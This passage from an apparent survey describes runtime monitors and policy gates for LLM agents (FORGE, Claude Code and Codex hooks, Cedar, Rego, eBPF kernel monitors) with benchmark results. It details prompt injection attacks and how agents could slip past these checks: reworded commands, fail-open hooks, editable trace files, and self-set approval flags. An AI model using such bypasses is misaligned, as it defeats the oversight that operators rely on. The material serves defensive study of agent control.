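The guarantee that no action denied by the policy ever runs depends on two conditions. The first is complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. Code that opens a raw network connection, for example, bypasses the wrapped libraries and is not checked.

The second condition is that the recorded facts are true and complete. If nobody has marked the vendor's folder as untrusted, the engine never derives the label. FORGE can also miss dependencies when a tool starts several tasks at once and their messages aren't recorded separately.

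Even when both conditions hold, FORGE, like any gate, allows an unsafe action if the policy permits it.

### When dependence overstates influence

FORGE can't determine which parts of the input a language model used, so it records the output as depending on every input message. For a single agent that keeps its whole history in context, nearly every earlier event then counts as an influence, and the graph is hardly more precise than a sequence. Once the agent has read one untrusted page, all its later actions are tainted, including those the page didn't influence. The user's next request is tainted too, because FORGE treats a user's message as depending on the last message the user saw.

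Like other policies that approximate non-interference, such a policy can therefore block harmless actions. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a missing dependency would be worse, since it would hide part of the history from the policy. Their remedy is to check where the individual arguments of a call came from, in addition to the label on the whole context. In simplified form, their rule for sending data is:

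```
Deny(a) :- IsSink(a), Tainted(a), Destination(a, v), not Anchored(v).
```

A value is anchored if it appears in the user's request or comes from a trusted record. If the user asks the agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague at a given address, the agent may send that email after reading the page. An address that appears only on the page is not anchored, so the gate blocks any email to it.

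Other rules require that the user asked for this kind of effect, such as a deletion, and that the agent chose the right target. The target is hard to check when a user asks the agent to delete "the largest file", because every file name comes from the same directory listing and provenance can't distinguish the right one. The policy instead finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. But after the deletion, a new listing would show the next file as the largest, and the agent could delete that one too. Another rule therefore blocks the deletion if any listing in the agent's context has a different largest file.

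These rules need more preparation than the two labels because an operator has to classify the effects of every tool, and someone has to anticipate the ways users describe targets. In one AgentDojo attack, the injected instruction is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris for the same dates as the user's request. The policy has no rule for hotel prices or ratings, so it allowed a few of these bookings.

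### Results on AgentDojo, and CaMeL

Palumbo and colleagues compared their provenance policy with one from FIDES, an information-flow system that forbids consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted content. They wrote both policies in Datalog and enforced them with FORGE, so only the policies differed. They used GPT-4o as the agent and ran each setting five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In the results below, the agent also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, one of AgentDojo's built-in defences.

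| Gate | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy preserved almost twice as much useful work as the FIDES policy with about the same protection, which supports checking individual arguments. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks than it did without a gate. The tool filter, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools based on the user's request, allowed more attacks but preserved more useful work.

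The benign firing rate was also high. The provenance policy refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 harmless runs (31%), and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151. The FIDES policy refused at least one call in 287 runs (59%), and the agent completed the task in 10 of them. Some of these refusals may have been correct, since an agent can propose a wrong call without any attack.

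AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful calls. Excluding attacks in which FORGE blocked every harmful call, the success rate with the provenance policy falls to 0.2%. The remaining successes all came from one travel task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel. The agent can do this without a tool call, so FORGE had nothing to intercept. The experiment used one standard type of attack, and an attacker who knew the policy might look for gaps like the one for hotel prices.

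CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) controls information flow through the design of the agent. According to Palumbo and colleagues, it separates control from data by planning before executing. For the vendor document, the plan might be to read the document, summarise it and give the summary to the user. Because the agent makes this plan before it reads the document, the injected text can distort the summary but can't add a step that emails an outsider.

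FORGE, by contrast, lets the agent choose its next step at any time and judges each proposed action. That makes it easier to add to an existing agent. It also suits tasks that are harder to plan in advance because their steps depend on the data, such as Progent's example of doing what Alice's email says. Palumbo and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDojo, so their experiment does not directly compare the two systems on security or completed work.

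### Customer service and approvals

For customer service, Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into several dozen rules each. All agents had the written policy in their prompts. Each model attempted each of the 164 tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it. The table gives the average share of successful attempts.

| Domain | Model | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
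|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Airline | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Retail | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.5% | 87.3% |

FORGE mainly helped where it intervened. For the 33 combinations of airline task and model in which it blocked at least one call, the success rate was 69.7% with FORGE and 38.6% without it. Some of the other differences are probably due to chance. For example, on airline tasks where FORGE never blocked GPT-5.2, the share of tasks that the model solved in all four attempts still rose from 51.6% to 64.5%.

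As with the original τ-bench, the score can miss violations. Palumbo and colleagues checked the retail runs without FORGE and found 17 in which the agent looked up product information before identifying the customer, 13 of which received full marks. FORGE's rules are also incomplete, since the airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, even if it referred to a different reservation.

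The checks themselves were fast. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the gate and 0.72 milliseconds as measured by the agent's software.

The graph matters more in MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a group of drugs affects a health outcome. One agent retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and needs a supervisor's approval each time another agent gives it a new assignment. In a shared log, an approval for one assignment might appear just before a request from another. FORGE's rule accepts an approval only if the requesting agent's current session depends on it.

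Over 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 requests to the FDA without approval. With FORGE, they attempted 40 such requests, and FORGE blocked them all. The agents sought approval only after these refusals, which named the tool for obtaining it, and then tried again. They reached the correct conclusion in all 15 trials in both settings, and the average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE.

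### Policies translated from English

Palumbo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the airline rules. Their method splits the English policy into numbered requirements and links every rule to one of them. The model then translates each rule back into English without access to the original requirement, which can reveal differences in meaning. Finally, the model revises the rules until their verdicts match those of a language-model judge on recorded runs, or until someone attributes the remaining disagreements to errors by the judge.

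They repeated the procedure five times and tested each resulting policy on three new tasks, with five trials per task. The agent succeeded in all 15 trials with the handwritten policy, and in 15, 15, 14, 13 and 10 trials with the translated ones. Three tasks are too few to estimate translation quality reliably.

Seven of the eight failures involved one task, in which the gate blocked a legitimate cancellation. The rules translated from the English policy added conditions to every cancellation. For example, they always required a reason covered by travel insurance, which the English policy requires only if the customer is relying on that insurance.

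The comparison with the judge could not reveal this error. The recorded runs contained three proposed cancellations, and the judge labelled all three forbidden, so a rule against all cancellations would have produced the same verdicts. The judge and the translator also used the same underlying model, so they could share a misreading. Winston and colleagues found translated rules that were too weak, whereas the rules here were too strict. Tests of a translated policy therefore need examples of permitted actions as well as forbidden ones.

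### Past conditions and later duties

Palumbo and colleagues partly concede the objection by Xiao and colleagues that FORGE's policies can't demand a later event, since they list temporal operators like those of MFOTL as a future extension, which would cover duties with deadlines. Meanwhile, a FORGE policy can make a later action conditional on the duty. In a trial with VS Code Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, they required a security scan after every edit before the agent could push its code to a shared repository:

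```
Covered(e) :- RecentEdit(e), PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Uncovered(e) :- RecentEdit(e), not Covered(e).
Deny(a) :- IsPush(a), Uncovered(e).
```

These simplified rules have the same purpose as "no edit since the tests passed" in the deployment policy. A scan from before the edit doesn't depend on the edit, so it doesn't count.

An agent could still make many edits and leave the scan until the end, when problems are harder to trace. Another rule therefore blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes are unscanned, so the agent must run a scan to continue. But an agent that makes one small edit and stops satisfies every rule without running a scan. ContrAgent would at least report the missing scan at the end of the session.

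### Causal Past Logic

FORGE keeps its graph in a central service. In *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026), each agent evaluates conditions itself, using only the events it can know about. The logic, CPL, is part of ZipperGen, a framework that derives each agent's part from one workflow the programmer writes for all of them. A CPL formula determines which branch of the workflow an agent takes.

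In Bollig's example, a test agent and a security agent examine a proposed code change, and a third agent, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The agents work concurrently, and messages may arrive late or in the wrong order. The part of the merge condition that concerns testing is:

`@TestRunner.candidate = candidate and @TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed)`

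The first part compares code versions, so a test of an older version doesn't count. The second part is a past-time formula about the test agent's own history. The operator `@TestRunner` evaluates it at the latest event of the test agent that the committer can know about. For an agent $B$ and a current event $e$, this is

$$\mathrm{last}_B(e) = \max\{f \in E_B : f \preceq e\},$$

where $E_B$ is the set of $B$'s events, and $f \preceq e$ means that $f$ happened before $e$ or is the same event.

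Suppose the test agent starts a test (its event 1), records a pass (2) and reports the pass (3). Another check then fails (4), and the agent sends a second report (5), which arrives late.

| Committer's step | Test events known | Latest known status | Test condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| receives the first report | 3 | passed | true |
| receives the merge proposal | 3 | passed | true |
| decides | 3 | passed | true, so it can merge |
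| receives the second report | 5 | failed | false |

A monitor with a complete log would detect the failure and block the merge. The committer can't know about the failure, so under CPL it merges if the security check has also passed. CPL correctly determines what the committer knew, but the merged code is still faulty. A workflow that must avoid this could have the test agent announce that all its checks are complete and make the committer wait for that announcement.

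To evaluate such formulas locally, each agent keeps a vector clock, which lists how many of each agent's events it knows of. It also stores the truth value of every part of every formula at each agent's latest known event, along with the data values the formulas need. Every message carries a copy of this information. For each agent, the receiver keeps whichever version is newer, so a delayed message can't overwrite later information.

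Bollig proved that the locally computed value always matches the formula's definition, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof covers the algorithm but not the Python program that implements it or the accuracy of the states the agents record.

For the code-review example, the monitor took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 KB to each message. With 16 basic conditions in the formula, the added data grew from 1.1 KB for 2 agents to 17 KB for 32. These measurements exclude the time to send the messages.

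In a small usability test, GPT-6 Astra wrote two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked. In one run, the model first placed *since* outside the `@` operator, which applied it to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests exposed the error.

### Datalog with uncertain facts

FORGE and CPL both treat each recorded fact as true or false, but some facts come from classifiers that can be wrong. In one of FORGE's trials, personal assistants answered questions from other agents about a man's calendar. The Datalog rule relied on a language model to detect whether a reply revealed why he was unavailable, such as a doctor's appointment. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a single undetected disclosure would be a privacy breach.

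*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities instead of converting them to true or false. In one example, a policy forbids sending an outside service anything that depends on a message about a confidential company. A classifier estimates a 45% probability that one earlier message is about that company and a 25% probability that another is. With a 50% threshold for each message, both count as harmless and the gate allows the call. But the probability that at least one of them is about the company could be as high as 70%.

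The combined probability depends on how the errors are related. Suppose an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to a vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 - (0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.272.$$

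However, the tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that file A contains, and file B may be sensitive in exactly the cases where A's redaction succeeds. The worst case is

$$\min(0.9,\, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.$$

If the gate blocks actions with a leak probability of 30% or more, it blocks this one only if it uses the worst-case probability. Repeating the redaction makes the difference larger. Two attempts with the same tool would both fail only 1% of the time if their failures were independent, but the risk remains 10% if the tool misses the same data both times.

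Calculating the worst case exactly means considering every combination of true and false facts, and their number doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that the resulting estimate $\hat{R}$ is never lower than the exact worst case $R$:

$$R \le \hat{R}.$$

A gate that allows an action only if $\hat{R}$ is below its limit may therefore block some acceptable actions, but the approximation never causes it to allow an action whose worst-case risk is too high.

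The researchers tested the method on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, InterCode and ATBench. With a risk limit of 50%, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded that limit and no others. A method that assumed independence missed about 30% of such actions on InterCode and 8% on ATBench.

The proof guarantees that the method misses none of these actions, so the experiment mainly shows that the method rarely blocks too much. The experiment doesn't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent, because the researchers generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random. They also left out runs that were too complex for the exact calculation.

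A check took 221 milliseconds on average for InterCode and 303 for ATBench. That is hundreds of times longer than FORGE's checks but short compared with the time a language model needs to propose an action. Long runs are a greater problem because the worst-case estimate can rise to 100% as an agent merges data from a growing number of uncertain sources, even if each source is almost certainly harmless. The gate would then block everything that depends on that data. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the classifiers and redaction tools fail, which is hard to guarantee when those tools read text that an attacker wrote.

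## Coding agents: checks on tool calls, commands and system calls

FORGE checks network requests made through the Python libraries it wraps, but not connections that other programs open. This exception covers much of a coding agent's work, because the agent mainly runs shell commands, and each command can start more programs. The level at which a gate records events therefore determines what it can check.

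### One test run, three records

Suppose an agent runs `go test ./...` to test a small web shop written in Go. This harmless command compiles the code, links it into a test program and runs that program, which reads some files and connects to a test database on the same computer. Three recorders might log the run as follows.

| Recorder | What it records | A policy it can check | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
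| agent software | one shell call with the text `go test ./...`, then its output | "ask before any command that contains `deploy`" | what the command does |
| process monitor | `bash` and `go`, then `compile`, `link` and `shop.test`, with their exit codes | "no program under the agent may start `git push`" | what each program reads and sends |
| kernel | source files opened, temporary files written, one connection to the database | "nothing that has read `.env` may connect to the internet" | what the user asked for |

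The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs need it for every file and connection. They make these requests through system calls. (Projects often keep passwords in `.env`.)

If the agent has written a test that starts the deployment script, the tool call is still `go test ./...`, and a gate that checks only this text gives the same verdict as before. The process monitor records an extra program, and the kernel records an extra connection. But the kernel's record contains only an address and some bytes, which could belong to a deployment or to a download. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for agent gates, notes that when an agent sends an email, a monitor at this level gets only calls such as `connect` and `write`. It therefore recommends kernel checks as a backstop behind a gate that has the session's context.

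In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. They found 1,361 policies and sorted them by what a monitor would need in order to check them.

| What the policy concerns | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning or communication | 17% | explain your reasoning before changes |
| the contents of files | 38% | prefer `const` over `let` |
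| a single command, file access or connection | 29% | never push directly to the main branch |
| several events | 16% | run all tests before committing |

History-dependent policies are a minority, but 81% of the projects have at least one. Only 26% of the rules about files, commands or connections specify everything a monitor needs to enforce them. The rest contain phrases like "all tests", which someone has to turn into a command.

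### Hooks in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both let users register hooks, which are programs that run at fixed points in the agent's loop. The `PreToolUse` hook runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs.

Anthropic illustrates this in its reference for Claude Code with a hook against destructive deletions. When the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, Claude Code goes through these steps:

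1. It compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, `Bash`, and the command with a narrower filter, `rm *`. If either doesn't match, the hook doesn't run.
2. It starts the hook's script and passes it the call as structured text in JSON format, including the tool's name and arguments.
3. The script searches the command for `rm -rf`. If it finds that text, it prints a verdict with the field `"permissionDecision": "deny"`.
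4. Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason.

A script can also block the call by exiting with code 2. If it exits with code 0 and prints nothing, Claude Code's ordinary permission rules apply.

The example is easy to get around, because `rm -r -f /tmp/build` deletes the same folder but doesn't contain the text `rm -rf`. Anthropic also describes the filter in step 1 as best-effort, and advises using the permission system instead of a hook for hard prohibitions.

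A hook can also fail, for example because its path is mistyped, its script crashes or it times out. By default, these failures don't block the call, and neither does exit code 1, even though Unix programs conventionally use it to report an error. A policy script that crashes on every call therefore leaves every call to the ordinary permission rules, and the user sees only an error notice. Users can change this default by setting `onFailure` to `block`, which requires version 2.1.295 or later.

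Codex hooks receive similar input to Claude Code hooks and accept the same `deny` verdict, according to OpenAI's *Hooks* as of May 2026. But Codex did not yet support `ask`, which hands the decision to a person. If a hook returned `ask`, Codex marked the hook as failed, reported the error and continued with the call. If a team had moved such a hook from Claude Code to Codex, the call would have gone ahead without the hook's question reaching anyone.

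OpenAI calls the hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. The hook intercepted only simple shell calls and did not intercept web searches. It therefore did not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

Mistral AI's coding agent, Vibe, has a similar default. A failed hook produces only a warning unless the user sets `strict` to true, which turns the failure into a refusal. This default is convenient for hooks that format code or send notifications, but a hook used as a safety gate should refuse by default when it fails.

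A hook script starts afresh for each call and keeps nothing in memory, so it needs a saved record to check earlier calls. Vaughan's blog post *AgentLTL and Temporal Logic for Procedural Compliance* sketches a solution for Codex. One hook runs after each call and appends the call and its result to a trace file. Another reads that file before the next call and blocks a deployment if no tests have run. This could enforce the deployment policy, but the sketch keeps the trace file in `/tmp`, where the agent's own shell commands can normally alter it.

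Both products start all matching hooks for an event at the same time. If one hook records proposed calls and another checks them, the second may read the record before it is complete, so a single program should do both.

### Cedar policies at a gateway

An organisation with many agents may prefer to keep one set of rules outside the agents' code. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore does this by placing a gateway between agents and their tools and checking each request there (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source authorization language that Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues developed mainly at Amazon (*Cedar*, 2024).

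A Cedar policy either permits or forbids requests that match a certain user, action and resource, and it can add conditions. The gateway combines the policies as follows:

- If any `forbid` policy matches, it refuses the request.
- If no `forbid` policy matches and at least one `permit` policy does, it allows the request.
- If nothing matches, it refuses the request.

Even a one-line rule can differ from the requirement it is meant to enforce. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let a user called John process refunds of "$500 or less", but the condition in the policy is `context.input.amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

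Each verdict depends only on the request and the data supplied with it. John could therefore process a hundred refunds of $499, since Cedar keeps no record of earlier ones. For the deployment policy, another program has to keep the history and supply it as attributes:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == Action::"deploy",
  resource
) when {
  context.tests_passed_since_edit &&
  context.approved
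};
```

The two attributes are the bits $s$ and $a$ of Havelund and Roşu's monitor. That monitor, or something like it, still has to update them after every event, and Cedar only combines their values.

The source of the attributes also matters. AWS says conditions in AgentCore can use data from the tool's arguments and the user's access token. The model writes the arguments, so it could set `approved` itself, as it could with Agent-C's `action_confirmed`. A trusted program would have to set the value or put it in the token.

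A missing attribute can lead Cedar to allow a forbidden action, because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring the policy above is harmless, because without a valid `permit` the gateway refuses the deployment. But suppose one policy permits all tools and another forbids deployment unless `context.approved` is true. If that attribute is missing, Cedar ignores the second policy and allows the deployment. Cedar's validator can find such mistakes in advance if developers declare which attributes are optional.

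Cedar's main advantage over a hook script is that a solver can analyse its policies before anyone uses them. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a developer of a to-do list application rewrites a rule to stop interns from creating lists. The solver compares the old and new rules and finds a request showing that interns can also no longer view lists they own. Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AgentCore uses automated reasoning to warn about policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. For the deployment policy, a solver could prove that no deployment passes while `approved` is false.

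### Rego and a trace in the request

Rego, the policy language of the general-purpose policy engine Open Policy Agent, is based on Datalog, the language of FORGE's policies. The security company Arcjet uses Rego to check agents' tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents*. Arcjet returns a decision before the action, and the application then has to stop the action or ask a person.

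The deployment policy can take a different form in Rego:

```
package agent

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "deploy"
    "approve" in input.trace
    some i
    input.trace[i] == "test_pass"
    not edit_after(i)
}

edit_after(i) if {
    some j
    input.trace[j] == "edit"
    j > i
}
```

The rule requires a position `i` at which the tests passed and after which no edit occurred. On the trace `edit, test_pass, approve`, position 1 qualifies (Rego counts from 0), so the policy allows the deployment. If another `edit` is added at the end, no position qualifies.

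Here too, the caller must send the trace with every request, because the evaluator doesn't store it. The search takes longer as the trace grows. Cedar couldn't run this search because it has no general loops and its collections are sets, which have no order. It could check whether a set of past events contains `approve`, but not whether an edit came after the tests.

These restrictions help make Cedar fast and analysable. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, found it 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications, none of which was an agent.

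### Google's model-judged gate

Neither language can determine whether a document is confidential or whether an email is what the user wanted. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a partial solution in AgentCore, whose Cedar policies can now test confidence scores from AWS's content classifiers. The rule is still deterministic, but its result depends on a score produced by a model.

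Google goes further and has a language model make the whole decision. Its semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, check that each proposed call matches what the user asked for and complies with company rules written in plain language, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*. If the call fails either check, Google's software replaces the agent model's response with a denial and the tool doesn't run.

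In Google's example, a finance agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses. The gate allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When a planning document contains hidden instructions to delete drafts, the gate blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. A Cedar policy could check the email addresses, but someone would have to label the messages that contain unreleased results.

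The judge also reads the conversation, so it gets some history without a separate monitor, but it can't look up facts such as the date of the earnings release. Google advises developers to put these in the agent's instructions. A deterministic evaluator always gives the same verdict for the same request and data, but Google warns that its judge's verdicts "may vary", so a call that the gate refused once might pass on a second attempt. Google recommends a trial run without enforcement. The gate also doesn't check streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece, so an agent that uses them bypasses it. Help Net Security reports no error rates for the judge.

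### Blocking and killing in the kernel

None of these gates tracks what a command does after it starts, but a monitor in the kernel can. On Linux, such a monitor usually uses eBPF. *AgentSight* (2025) explains that eBPF began as a network packet filter and is now a small virtual machine inside the kernel. Administrators can load their own monitoring programs into it, and the kernel verifies that each program ends and uses memory safely before running it.

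Such a program can attach at two kinds of places, which give it different powers:

- Linux security modules use hooks at which the kernel asks for permission just before it carries out an operation. A program attached there can return an error, and the operation doesn't happen.
- Tracepoints report what has happened. A program attached there can only react, for example by killing the process responsible.

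In Basin and colleagues' terms, an operation is preventable at a security hook but only observable at a tracepoint. If a process sends a password in its first network message, killing it afterwards stops the second message but doesn't recover the password.

ActPlane uses both. Its rules can *block* an operation in advance, *kill* the process afterwards, or only *notify* the agent. One of its rules, adapted here from committing code to pushing it, reads:

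```
kill exec "git" "push"
  if AGENT unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.go"
```

ActPlane kills `git push` unless `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a Go file. This is the *since* condition of the deployment policy, applied to events from the kernel. ActPlane takes the test result from the program's exit code, not from the model's report. The rule also applies if `git push` runs inside a script. It triggers when `git` starts, so the kill probably comes before any code leaves the computer.

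To enforce rules about data, ActPlane attaches labels to processes, files and connections. A process that reads `.env` receives a label, passes it to every file it writes and every process it starts, and can't lose it. A rule can then block connections from labelled processes. A long-running process may collect so many labels that ActPlane blocks harmless work, as with FORGE's taint labels.

The rule about `git push` checks the command, not its effects, so an agent can still push untested code. Suppose the agent commits code, edits the files again, runs the tests successfully and then pushes. The rule is satisfied because the tests passed after the last edit, but `git push` sends the committed version, which nobody tested. The rule also wouldn't match if the agent used its own client instead of `git`. Zheng and colleagues point out that the client's file and network operations would still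 be visible, but a rule would have to refer to those operations instead.

All kernel monitors also depend on the kernel. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which tracks agents' processes and files, treats the agent's software as untrusted but assumes that an attacker hasn't gained kernel privileges. An agent running with administrator rights may break that assumption.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes combining the two levels. A first check evaluates the tool call, including the agent's identity and the origin of its input, and produces a list of permitted system operations. This check can take into account the agent's reason for writing a file. An eBPF program enforces the list, starting before the tool runs, so the limits apply even if the tool does more than its description states.

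Sysdig, a security company, sells a product that also records both levels. It claims that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (November 2026). It is plausible that the kernel records more, since even the test run above started several programs. But Sysdig describes the figure as an "early insight", with no published sample or method, and the ratio must depend heavily on what the agents do. The product blocks forbidden actions before they run and kills the process if one gets through. OpenAI disclosed in an August 2026 incident report that agents had reached real systems outside their authorised scope, and Help Net Security mentions a similar disclosure by Anthropic.

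### How much the kernel adds

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane with 38 rules from their study of instruction files. For each rule, a language model wrote two compliant runs and three violations. One violation used a direct tool call, one put the forbidden operation in a script, and one hid it behind a harmless-looking command. A violation counted as resolved only if the gate intervened and the agent then complied.

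| Gate | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant runs disrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| language model judging tool calls | 44 | 28 |
| text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with a bare error | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with an explanation | 86 | 18 |

The gates performed about equally well on direct violations, but the three that check tool calls scored almost zero on hidden ones because the forbidden operation wasn't in the call.

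The versions in the last two rows both detected about three quarters of the violations. In those detected cases, the agent went on to comply 98% of the time when ActPlane named the rule and the remedy, but only 31% of the time when it received a bare error such as "operation not permitted". Sankar and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from explanations, but they measured completed tasks rather than compliance. Their agents also always received at least a clear refusal, whereas a kernel error can look like an ordinary fault.

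ActPlane also disrupted 18 of the compliant runs, almost one in four, mostly because a rule was too broad. These runs were designed to come close to violations, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. Language models wrote the rules for most of the gates and judged all the outcomes. Zheng and colleagues also designed the benchmark around the indirect violations that ActPlane can detect. The result is good evidence that tool-call gates miss such violations, but weaker evidence of how often these violations occur.

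A second experiment used 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent into unsafe actions. Without a gate, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service, such as an upload to its file store. Suitable rules existed for the service changes, but the agent achieved the same effect by a route that ActPlane's hooks didn't cover.

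### Changes between check and use

A file can change after a gate has checked it, just as an order can ship between Agent-C's check and the cancellation. Suppose a hook reads `deploy.sh`, finds nothing wrong and allows `bash deploy.sh`. If a background process rewrites the file before the shell opens it, the shell runs a script that the hook never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability.

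Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerabilities in language-model agents, where data can change after an agent checks it and before the agent acts on it. Using 66 realistic tasks, they tested rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the checked data had changed, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the action. All three together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one other paper on the subject. That paper examined ten open-source browser agents and showed that, in all of them, a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

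A security hook in the kernel narrows this gap because the kernel waits for the monitor's decision before it opens a file or makes a connection. ActPlane's *block* works this way, unlike its *kill*. Neither helps with facts outside the computer. For example, if a manager withdraws an approval, the monitor still treats it as valid until the withdrawal event arrives.

### Delay and unnecessary questions

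With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build, which starts far more programs and opens far more files. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. The median times for individual operations, in microseconds, show which ones account for the overhead.

| Operation | Without ActPlane | With 100 rules |
|---|---|---|
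| start a program | 248.30 | 317.03 |
| open a file | 0.58 | 13.40 |
| write to a file | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| open a connection | 0.58 | 3.17 |

Opening a file took 23 times as long, but a thousand file opens would add only about 13 milliseconds. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent needs to recover from a refusal. A hook in Claude Code or Codex usually starts a new program for every call, which probably takes longer than the kernel's checks but is still short for an agent. If a hook stalls, however, both products wait up to ten minutes by default.

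People are much slower than any of these checks, and a person who has to approve too many harmless actions may stop reading the requests, which security engineers call approval fatigue. None of the evaluations here measured it, but their false alarms indicate how often a gate might interrupt someone for no reason. ActPlane intervened in 16% of the workplace tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. In AgentSpec's code experiment, about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

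A trial period without enforcement can reveal such rates before the rules disrupt anyone's work. According to AWS, AgentCore has a `LOG_ONLY` mode that records verdicts without enforcing them. Google recommends the same for its judge, and Sysdig's policies start with alerts only. A team can then count how often a rule fires on harmless work and narrow it before it blocks a call or refers it to a person. Because nothing is blocked during the trial, real violations also go through.

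## Recorded attacks replayed through MonPoly

Before a trial period, a team can estimate how often its rules would fire by applying a monitor to runs that others have recorded. Kekatos and colleagues did this with MonPoly, which checks temporal rules involving data and time limits. They translated recorded runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge into events and compared MonPoly's verdicts with the benchmarks' own labels. They ran no agent, so they checked every rule against the same behaviour.

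AgentDojo's recordings include successful attacks, failed attacks and runs without any attack. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains only attacks, in the form of 483 chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call is harmful. In one chain, the user asks the agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to delete all ZIP files, which destroys the only remaining copy. An automated pipeline wrote the turns before the last one, so these aren't recordings of a live agent, but the pipeline ran each call in a simulated environment to check that the call worked.

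For R-Judge, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, collected 569 records of agents at work, and human annotators labelled each one safe or unsafe. (The replay used 571 records.)

### Five rules and a list of keywords

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval at some point in the run before a certain type of risky action. For destructive actions, the rule is `always (destructive → once approve)`.

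The event mapping determines an action's type by searching the tool's name for keywords.

| Type of action | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|
| destructive | `delete`, `cancel`, `purge` |
| removing a protection | `disable`, `unlock` |
| financial | `transfer`, `buy`, `invoice` |
| sending data out | `send_email`, `share`, `upload` |
| operating or configuring a device | `set_`, `execute`, `activate` |
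| approval | `confirm`, `approve`, `consent` |

One STAC chain consists of the calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The mapping drops the first two calls because they match no keyword, and turns the rest into `approve, destructive`. The approval comes before the deletion, so the rule holds and MonPoly reports nothing.

But this chain is one of the recorded attacks, and its "approval" is only a tool call that the agent makes. Agent-C's `action_confirmed` has the same weakness.

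### What the rules flagged

| Corpus | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the corpus has none |
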